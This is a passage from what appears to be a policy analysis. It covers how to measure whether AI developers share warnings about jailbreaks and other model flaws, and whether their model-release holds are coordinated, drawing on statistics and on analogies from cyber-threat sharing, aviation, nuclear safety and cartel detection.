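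The first delay should be measured from when any employee records the problem to when someone at the receiving company acknowledges the warning. The sending time can be misleading, because a warning may go unread. OpenAI's notice about the Medicare break-in sat in a general inbox for almost 36 hours. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum warned that information may not reach the people who need it if nobody is responsible for receiving it.

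Measurements of the second delay have to include flaws that nobody has fixed. Suppose a company receives warnings about ten flaws, fixes four within five days and still hasn't fixed the other six after two months. It fixed 40% of the flaws within 30 days. That figure describes its record more fairly than its average repair time for completed fixes, which looks excellent at five days or less.

### Auditing what a company sends

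In a hypothetical audit of 40 qualifying findings drawn at random from a company's records, the auditor finds that the company shared 18, or 45%. A different 40 would probably have given a slightly different figure. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true figure in about 95 of every 100 such audits. Here it runs from about 31% to 60%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the company leaves many qualifying findings unshared, but can't tell whether it shares more or less than half.

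If next year's sample gives 22 out of 40, the company may announce that its sharing rose from 45% to 55%, but the rise could easily be chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 22 percentage points either way. A sample of 160 would roughly halve each year's margin of error. A company with only 60 qualifying findings a year doesn't need a sample, because the auditor can read every one.

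The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the company recorded only half of what it found and shared none of the rest, its true rate would be 22.5%, which is outside the interval. The 45% also gives every finding the same weight. A company could share its 18 mildest flaws and withhold the 22 worst, so the auditor should report a separate rate for the most serious findings.

### Estimating how many flaws nobody has found

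In another invented case, two companies search separately for jailbreaks that work on both their models. The first finds 50, the second finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. Together they know of 50 + 40 − 20 = 70 jailbreaks. If they pool their lists, the first company learns of 20 new jailbreaks and the second learns of 30.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many flaws exist. The second company found 20 of the first company's 50, or 40%. If it was equally likely to find any flaw, its list of 40 should be about 40% of the total, so the total would be about 100 (50 × 40 / 20). About 30 flaws would then be unknown to both companies, and sharing between the two could not reveal them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

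The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a flaw on the first company's list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second's. AI developers' searches probably aren't independent, because developers read the same public collections of jailbreaks and some flaws are easy for anyone to find. Both increase the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. If there were 200 flaws, independent searches of this size would have about ten in common. If they had 20 in common instead, the formula would give an estimate of 100, half the true number.

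Searching in different places has the opposite effect. If one company concentrates on biology and the other on hacking, they might have only five flaws in common, and the formula would give an estimate of 400. An auditor could reduce the problem by calculating a separate estimate for each subject.

Sharing also means the companies' findings are no longer independent, because a company that has received its rival's list can "find" everything on it. The auditor should therefore count only the flaws each company found before hearing about them from the other. Someone also has to judge when two differently worded prompts exploit the same flaw, and that judgement can change the estimate substantially.

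### Estimating the reduction in risk

In a third invented example, outside testers attack the recipients' models before and after a round of warnings. For flaws that the senders shared, the attacks' success rate falls from 60% to 20%, or 40 percentage points. The models may have been getting safer anyway, so the testers also try flaws that the senders had found but not yet shared. For those, the rate falls from 58% to 45%, or 13 points. Subtracting the second fall from the first gives an estimated effect of 40 − 13 = 27 points.

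This estimate assumes that defenses against both groups of flaws would have improved equally without sharing. That assumption fails if the senders shared the easiest flaws first. Choosing at random which flaws to send first removes that bias, although small groups could still differ by chance. Attacking a model a thousand times with one jailbreak doesn't help much, since it tests only one flaw. A fix for a shared flaw may also block some of the unshared ones, in which case 27 points underestimates the effect of sharing.

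The experiment needs some flaws that the recipients haven't heard about, but permanently withholding half the warnings would leave people exposed. Staggering the warnings avoids most of this harm. Suppose the senders know of 40 flaws and report 20 immediately and the other 20 four weeks later. The delay adds 20 × 4 = 80 weeks of exposure in total across the 20 delayed flaws. Withholding those 20 for a year would add 20 × 52 = 1,040 weeks.

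Staggering is still worse for safety in the short run than sending everything immediately. Senders should therefore exclude from the experiment any flaw that attackers already use or that could help cause mass casualties, and send it at once. The results would then not cover the most serious flaws. For the rest, staggering may reduce safety very little. If the recipients' engineers can deal with only half of the flaws, or 20 a month, the others will have to wait anyway, and drawing lots only changes which ones wait.

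### Cyber warnings: plenty of volume, little context

The US government has run a large exchange of cyber warnings, called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), since 2016. It is a free and voluntary service from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Participants, including companies, public bodies and industry information-sharing centres, exchange machine-readable details of attacks, such as a web address that attackers use. The table gives figures from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of CISA's parent department.

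| Year | Items shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

By 2024, AIS had almost recovered in the number of items shared, but it still had about a third of its 2020 participants. A single company that joined in March 2024 supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. A single participant also caused the 2022 collapse, when a federal partner that had shared about 9 million items stopped taking part. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* also describes inadequate outreach by CISA.

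These figures suggest that most participants received far more than they gave. They weren't necessarily withholding information, because a small company may see few attacks worth reporting. To tell whether they were, an auditor would need to know what each participant had found, and the published audit doesn't include that.

The number of items is also a poor measure of their value. The inspector general's earlier audit, DHS OIG (2022), found that CISA had increased participation but made limited progress on quality. Defense One (2022) reported that most items lacked the context people needed to decide what to do. AIS costs about $1 million a month on average. If it cost that much in both 2023 and 2024, the cost per item fell from roughly $11 to just over $1, almost entirely because of one new contributor. It would have fallen just as far if nobody had used the new items.

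There is little evidence on outcomes. In the 2025 audit, the participants that DHS OIG interviewed called AIS useful and effective, but only ten of the 135 it approached gave any feedback, and none of the ten was a federal body. People who find a service useful are probably more likely to answer questions about it. The audit didn't measure whether participants suffered fewer successful attacks than similar organisations outside AIS.

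AI developers can learn from AIS not to judge a channel by its volume, but fixes can take longer for AI. A computer can add a malicious web address to a blocklist in seconds. To block a jailbreak, engineers may have to build a new filter or retrain a model, then check that the model still answers legitimate questions. The delay between receiving a report and fixing the problem therefore matters much more for AI. The Forum also has only six members, so a few of them will supply a large part of what is shared.

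### Aviation: reports that nobody put together

American airlines have shared safety data for much longer, with better results, but a recent accident shows how such a system can fail. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, the accident investigator, gave Congress its findings in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

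Pilots had filed about 18 voluntary reports a year in one reporting system on close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. Automatic tracking recorded helicopters and aeroplanes within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 390 times a month, or about 4,700 times a year. By that count, pilots reported about 0.4% of encounters, though many may have looked routine to them. Helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of an aeroplane 5.6 times a month, or 67 times a year, which would put the reporting rate at about 27%. Both percentages are rough, since the periods and areas differ and other systems held more reports, but the definition of a close call changes the estimated rate about seventyfold. An AI company that could decide which items qualify for sharing could therefore control its own score.

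The warnings also failed to reach people who could have acted on them. Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pool safety data in a programme called ASIAS, but the Army didn't take part. The airline involved took part but couldn't see the automatic measurements of how close aircraft had come to each other, and it often reviewed collision alarms only several months later. Helicopter operators mostly didn't know that their aircraft had set off alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

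The FAA had access to most of this data and still missed the danger. Its automatic system flagged 874 events around the airport over about three years, but reviewers, who judged mainly whether somebody had broken a rule, classified none as a near collision. A warning of this kind could look like a success by the first four indicators, because somebody shares it, it arrives, and a reviewer closes the case. Only a test of whether the risk had fallen would show the problem. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, which summarises the accident report, lists the absence of effective data sharing and analysis as one of several contributing factors.

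The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports that an investigator told the board that managers had also discouraged staff from filing reports that made a facility look bad. AI companies could easily do the same. If a company's score drops whenever its testers find a flaw, the testers have a reason to find fewer. An evaluator should score a company on the share of its findings that it passes on, never on how many it has.

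ASIAS has attracted many members, growing from seven airlines in 2007 to more than 220 operators, according to its *History*. To prevent free-riding, it requires members to be willing to share data, but its recruitment page says joining is free. The data goes to an independent steward instead of directly to competitors, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, does the analysis. Contributions are still uneven. Some years ago, the Flight Safety Foundation reported that business operators had supplied about 12,000 voluntary safety reports and airlines more than ten times as many, although airlines also fly far more.

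Nobody can say with much precision how many lives information sharing in aviation has saved. The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. A MITRE article credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry that began in 1997 and led to ASIAS. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* more cautiously credits the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". ASIAS began in 2007, near the end of that period, so it can't explain much of the decline. The comparison with flaws not yet shared is meant to separate the effect of sharing from these other causes by measuring what would have changed anyway.

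Reporting a dangerous capability reveals an AI developer's progress to competitors, whereas an airline's report of a near miss contains little that a competitor could use. AI reporting is also harder to audit. Radar detects close encounters between aircraft whether or not pilots report them, but no instrument counts the jailbreaks that a company's own testers find, so an auditor has to start from records the company controls. Outside testers could provide a partial check by reporting a mild flaw to one developer when it also affects rivals' models, then recording whether and when the rivals hear about it. The testers would have to tell the rivals themselves after a short, fixed period.

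### Nuclear power: private grades with consequences

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which their experienced staff inspect one another's plants. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% of the time by 2010. Running time measures reliability, and safety only indirectly. A plant with fewer faults shuts down less often, but operators also had a strong commercial reason to keep their plants running.

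Researchers have mostly judged INPO favourably. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes it as a surprising success for self-regulation. Wolak and Taylor credit it with thorough monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk, but count it as one of several reasons for the industry's record. This research does not separate INPO's effect from that of other changes after the accident, including changes in federal regulation.

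INPO deals with free-riding by giving each plant a confidential numerical grade and following up on problems. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, also lists the involvement of chief executives, pressure from the rest of the industry and effects on insurance rates among the reasons it works. Operators have an unusual financial interest in each other's conduct because US law in effect makes nuclear plants insure one another, according to Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the federal regulator. Devanney also says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

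AI developers don't have a comparable arrangement, and an accident at one company might send its customers to another. INPO also has a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Askell and colleagues thought might help explain its success. INPO and the NRC jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's submission under an international nuclear safety treaty. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for the oil industry in 2010, the commission's co-chairman said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported.

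INPO's private grades would be easier to copy. Each year, the chief executive of each Forum member could receive the company's five scores beside the averages for the other members. An executive who learned that the company took 40 days to fix flaws that others fixed in ten would have reason to ask why, and the public wouldn't learn which company was slow. Unlike a low-scoring INPO member, a slow developer wouldn't pay more for insurance.

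### Totals that would be safe to publish

The public needs less detail than the chief executives to judge whether the channel works.

| Safe to publish | Keep confidential |
|---|---|
| Number of items sent, as a range, in broad categories | Prompts, methods and affected models |
| Share of audited findings that members sent, with its interval | Each member's own share |
| Largest contributor's portion, and how many members sent nothing | The contributors' names |
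| Percentage of warnings that arrived within 7 days and of flaws that recipients fixed within 30 | Dates for individual items |
| Average fall in attack success for flaws that recipients have since fixed | Success rates for flaws that still work |

With only six members, exact totals can reveal how much one member shared. Suppose the Forum announces that members sent 60 items, and five of them publish figures that add up to 58. Anyone can then work out that the sixth sent two. If the Forum gives a range of 50 to 75 instead, the sixth could have sent anything from none to 17. Attackers might also learn from a line reading "biological weapons, one item" that a flaw exists and where to look, so the Forum should merge any category with only a few items into a larger one. It could also wait six months before publishing, to give recipients time to fix any flaws reported to them.

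Government auditors already publish figures like these. DHS OIG reported the largest AIS contributor's portion without naming the company. It did describe the company as a cybersecurity platform and give the month it joined, which may be enough for people in the industry to guess which company it was. The law behind AIS also required inspectors general from several departments to report jointly to Congress every two years. The latest joint report, Commerce Department OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act*, came out in December 2025.

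After the Washington collision, the NTSB asked the FAA to create a public database of close encounters and their locations, which can help pilots avoid future ones. It also asked the FAA to notify the operators involved while the data is still available, and asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit the FAA's data sharing and publish the results. AI developers could adopt the prompt notices and the public audit. They shouldn't copy the public database, because publishing the details of a working jailbreak would help attackers.

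The auditor would need the right to publish these totals on a date fixed in advance, without the members' approval. Otherwise the members could withhold the figures in bad years, using security as a pretext.

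## Measuring whether release decisions are coordinated

If a warning works, an outside tester can find that an attack has become harder. Outsiders have less clear evidence to look for when a company holds back a model, because they rarely know when it would otherwise have appeared. If two companies hold back models at about the same time, they may have agreed to do so, one may have copied the other, a government may have pressured both, or both may have run into the same problem.

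When rival developers restrict and release models at similar times, it can look like they have an agreement even if a government is responsible for the timing. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 within 14 days of each other. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone eight days later, according to Quartz (2026). The US government had ordered Anthropic's restriction, requested OpenAI's and approved the end of both.

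### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Timing | Who knows beforehand | Reasons the companies give | What a company does when a rival holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Holds start when an agreed condition occurs, and often end together | The other companies | The agreed condition, unless the agreement is secret | Holds too, even with a safe model ready to sell |
| Imitation | One company acts after another's announcement | Only the company that acts first | Often the rival's example | Copies the hold if that looks attractive, and can stop at any time |
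| Government pressure | Holds cluster around an official decision | The government | An order or a request, sometimes with a complaint | Carries on unless officials want it to hold as well |
| Common cause | Holds cluster around an accident or a new level of ability, in no fixed order | Nobody | Each company's own tests or incidents | Carries on unless its own model has the problem |

Companies choose which reasons to give, so their stated reasons are fairly weak evidence. Complaints are somewhat more informative, because if Anthropic and OpenAI had arranged the holds between themselves, they would have had little reason to argue against them in public. In June, Anthropic wrote that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* quotes Sam Altman saying he didn't like "the idea of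 the government picking the customers".

The explanations can also combine. A government might broker an agreement, or an accident might lead one company to pause and a second to copy the pause. The most useful cases for telling the explanations apart involve a company that doesn't have the problem. Suppose company A holds a model because it failed a hacking test, while company B's model passes the same test and no official has asked B to wait. If B postpones its planned launch anyway, a common cause and government pressure become unlikely, which leaves imitation or agreement. If B also knew about A's hold before the public did, agreement becomes more likely than imitation.

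### Five indicators

The example of A and B already uses some of the evidence that an evaluator would want. In full, the evaluator should look for:

- a trigger that the companies wrote down in advance
- notice to rivals before the decision
- a measurable commercial cost
- rivals that decline to take advantage
- outside verification.

A written trigger stops a company from choosing a flattering reason for its release decision afterwards. Two companies with separate triggers can still be acting independently, so a shared trigger is much better evidence of coordination. For example, they could use the Forum's jailbreak ratings and agree to delay releasing any model with an unfixed jailbreak rated above a certain level.

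A developer has to tell rivals privately that it may hold a release, before the decision is final. Anyone can copy a hold after reading a public announcement, so an announcement doesn't help show whether developers agreed to hold or one imitated another.

The cost of a hold is evidence that the hold was real, but not that anyone agreed to it. This cost is usually smaller than the new model's expected sales because customers go on using the old model. Suppose the old model earns $8 million a day and the new one would earn $10 million. A 30-day hold then costs $2 million a day, or $60 million in total. If engineers needed the first 20 days to finish the new model anyway, only the remaining 10 days count, and the hold cost $20 million.

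A rival is declining to take advantage only if it has a competing model ready and a commercial reason to launch it, but waits. An evaluator therefore needs to know what each rival had ready, which is also why outside verification matters.

A and B would meet all five indicators if they had signed a common trigger in March, A had warned B two days before deciding to hold, both had lost sales, B had kept a finished model off the market, and an auditor had confirmed all this from their records.

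### How economists detect secret cartels

Members of a secret cartel try to look like independent competitors, so economists search their prices for signs of an agreement. Harrington and Imhof describe three such signs in *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*. A collusive marker is a pattern more typical of collusion than of competition, a structural break is an abrupt change in how prices behave, and an anomaly is a pattern that competition can't easily explain.

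Unusually steady prices are a sign of collusion. A competitive firm changes its price when its costs change, but cartel members have to consult one another first. *A variance screen for collusion* (2006) examined a conspiracy to rig bids for frozen perch. After the conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16%, while the standard deviation, a measure of how widely prices vary, rose by more than 200%. Harrington and Imhof report that the standard deviation was 2.2% of the average price during the cartel and 9.5% afterwards. Costs were also steadier during the cartel, but the difference was proportionally much smaller (15.8% against 22.1%), so it can't explain the change in prices.

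Changes over time can expose a cartel too. In 123 of 139 auctions for road paving in Japan, the winning bid was between 91% and 95% of the maximum allowed. In the other 16, it equalled the minimum, which was always below 85%. Harrington and Imhof attribute the gap to a cartel that sometimes failed to agree or had to compete with outsiders. They think a cartel's end is easier to detect than its beginning, because members can raise prices gradually to avoid suspicion but can't control a collapse.

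Release dates might contain similar signs. Suppose four models go on sale 5, 12, 40 and 71 days after passing their developers' final checks, an average of 32 days. For the next four models, the delays are 30, 30, 30 and 31 days. The average has hardly changed, but the variation has almost disappeared, which suggests that the developers now follow a common waiting period. If the change came in the week that a government introduced a 30-day review, the review would be a better explanation than a private agreement. If three rivals launch models within days of a hold ending, and all three models had been ready for weeks, the rivals had probably been waiting for the hold to end.

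The comparison with cartels has limits, because a cartel hides its cooperation, while developers that want credit for restraint may exaggerate theirs. In *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, a presentation of the perch research, Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and Taylor say that a good screen should be costly to avoid even for firms that know about it. A test for cooperation should instead be costly to fake. Any company can call an ordinary delay a safety pause, but it loses money by leaving a finished product unsold.

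AI developers also produce far less data. Harrington and Imhof describe software that correctly classified 84% of a sample of 584 Swiss tenders as rigged or competitive. The researchers could train it because investigators had already established which tenders were rigged, but no comparable collection of confirmed joint holds exists.

Even a fairly accurate screen for something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged, and a screen correctly classifies 84% of the rigged tenders and 84% of the honest ones. It flags 42 rigged tenders and 152 honest ones, so only about one flagged tender in five is rigged. Harrington and Imhof therefore treat a positive result as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Because no single screen finds every cartel, the OECD (2023) recommends using several. An evaluator of release decisions should likewise not rely on dates alone.

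### Counting rivals' releases during a hold

The simplest test of whether rivals held back is to count their releases. In a hypothetical example, rivals normally make three major releases a month, so an observer would expect six during a two-month hold but counts only two.

The Poisson model gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently at a steady average rate. With six releases expected, the probability of seeing two or fewer is

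e⁻⁶ × (1 + 6 + 6²/2) = 0.0025 × 25 ≈ 0.06.

The three terms in the brackets correspond to zero, one and two releases. Even if the hold had no effect, rivals would make two or fewer releases about 6% of the time.

That doesn't mean there is a 94% chance that the rivals held back. If restraint would have halved their expected releases to three, the probability of two or fewer would be about 42%, roughly seven times as high as without restraint. An observer who had put the chance of restraint at 10% should now raise it to about 43%, so even after a two-thirds drop in releases, it would still be slightly more likely that the rivals hadn't held back.

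A quiet period is even weaker evidence of coordination when releases are bunched. Meta, Google and Reflection made four releases in total on October 12, 13, 15 and 16, 2026. If releases always came in pairs, the observer would expect three pairs in two months. The probability of seeing at most one pair, and so two releases or fewer, would be e⁻³ × (1 + 3), or about 20%. A quiet period is even less surprising when a hold begins just after a bunch of launches.

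Bunching also makes it harder to show that rivals took advantage of a hold. The probability of ten or more releases in two months is about 8% if releases are independent and about 18% if they come in pairs. A rush of launches during a hold might therefore be unrelated to it.

An observer who checks many holds will probably find a striking result by chance. Even if eight separate holds had no effect on rivals, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing two or fewer releases during at least one of them. It would be better to choose the holds and the counting rule in advance, then combine the results. Over four two-month holds, the observer would expect 24 releases. The probability of seeing eight or fewer would be about 0.02% if releases were independent and 0.8% if they came in pairs. Seeing only eight would therefore be strong evidence of a slowdown if the holds didn't overlap, but many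 of the holds in 2026 did.

Even then, the count wouldn't show why releases slowed. A shortage of chips, a new government review or a frightening accident could slow every developer's releases at once.

### Comparing the attempts so far

The next table applies the five indicators to the attempts at coordination so far. "Met" means public evidence supports the indicator, "not met" means the known terms leave it out or the known facts contradict it, and "unknown" means the answer is private or not yet available. Only a published confirmation counts as outside verification of what a company did.

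The indicator for rivals holding back isn't met if any rival released a competing model within 60 days, whatever the reason, or if the arrangement is known not to have led any rival to hold back. The table leaves out Musk's plan for peer review and Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing because no group of companies has adopted either.

| Attempt | Trigger in advance | Notice to rivals | Measurable cost | Rivals held back | Outside verification |
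|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, 2025 | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Their reported testing deal, 2026 | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| White House commitments, White House Accord and Paris Call | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
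| Seoul commitments | Met | Not met | Unknown | Unknown | Not met |
| OpenAI's Charter | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's competitor clauses | Met | Not met | Unknown | Unknown | Not met |
| Restricted releases: Trusted Access, Mythos Preview, Gemini 4 Argon | Unknown | Unknown | Met | Not met | Met |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Not met | Unknown | Met | Not met | Met |
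| OpenAI's summer training pause | Unknown | Unknown | Met | Not met | Not met |
| OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra | Met | Unknown | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not met | Not met |
| OpenAI's September pause and cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Anthropic's November delay | Not met | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not met |
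| *Pacing the Frontier* and the September calls to slow down | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not met |

No attempt meets more than two of the indicators. None is known to have involved advance notice to rivals, and no rival is known to have withheld a finished model from sale because another company was withholding its own. Many of the attempts were never meant to affect releases, so not meeting the indicators doesn't mean they failed.

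Some written promises include a trigger, but no known delay has followed from a trigger that depended on a rival's behaviour. Holds often visibly disadvantaged the developer, but most lacked a clear trigger that outsiders could read beforehand. Astra's delay is the only case with both such a trigger and a visible disadvantage, and it followed OpenAI's own framework. It is good evidence that a company can keep its own rule when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, but it provides little evidence about whether companies coordinate.

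Outsiders can confirm a restricted release more easily than a pause in training. Customers noticed when Fable 5 disappeared, and Project Glasswing's members could use Mythos Preview while the public couldn't. A company can stop or continue reinforcement learning without any customer noticing. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration about the Astra delay, but nobody outside the company has published a check of whether it stopped the internal work it said it had.

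The most important unknown about the holds is whether competitors had advance notice of them. Mythos Preview is the most likely case, because the competitors that took part in Glasswing may have learned of Anthropic's plans before the announcement. But they would have learned of them as users of the model, and there is no evidence that Anthropic asked them to hold back their own models.

The signatories of the White House Accord may develop a closer arrangement. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), they agreed in December to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, but the article doesn't mention joint decisions on releases. SpaceXAI and Nvidia, which weren't Forum members, would need some way to take part. If the Forum began to carry notices of planned holds, the Accord's entry for notice would change, but the Forum would also need to keep records that outsiders could eventually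 check.

### The records companies need to keep now

Companies can't reconstruct most of this evidence later. An engineer who remembers a model as nearly ready may be wrong by a month, and everyone's memory may become kinder to the company after a successful pause. To make a later test possible, each developer would need to keep dated records of:

- when each model passed its final checks, and every planned launch date, including dates that it later changed
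- what would trigger a hold, and every occasion when a model came close to the trigger but the company released it anyway
- contacts with rivals and governments about releases, with the time and subject of each
- the reasons for a hold, the expected loss of sales and the extra work it would require, all written before the announcement
- what managers proposed and decided when they heard about a rival's hold
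- the computing power that training runs used, so that an evaluator can confirm when one stopped.

Near misses are easy to overlook. If a company's models came close to the trigger for a hold ten times, and the company held only the two that weren't selling well, a record of just those two holds would make the company look much better than it should.

A company could keep its launch plans secret and still preserve a record of them by giving copies to an independent custodian or publishing a hash of each document, which is a short code computed from the file. If the company later produces the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the contents haven't changed. A match proves that the document existed when the hash was published, but not that it described the company's real plans, so an evaluator would still need to compare it with engineering logs and interview staff.

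Lawyers may resist keeping such records because a plaintiff could use them to argue that the companies had made an illegal agreement. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warns that efforts to make developers' claims verifiable must not become cover for practices that harm consumers, so the custodian should keep each company's plans from its rivals.

Anthropic's November delay would be a good first case to study. Anthropic could deposit its original training schedule and the forecasts it made before the announcement. OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI could deposit the release plans they had on 30 November and any changes they make before 29 January 2027, when the 60-day window closes. If one of them postpones a model that was ready to launch, an evaluator would have dated evidence of whether Anthropic's delay contributed to the decision.
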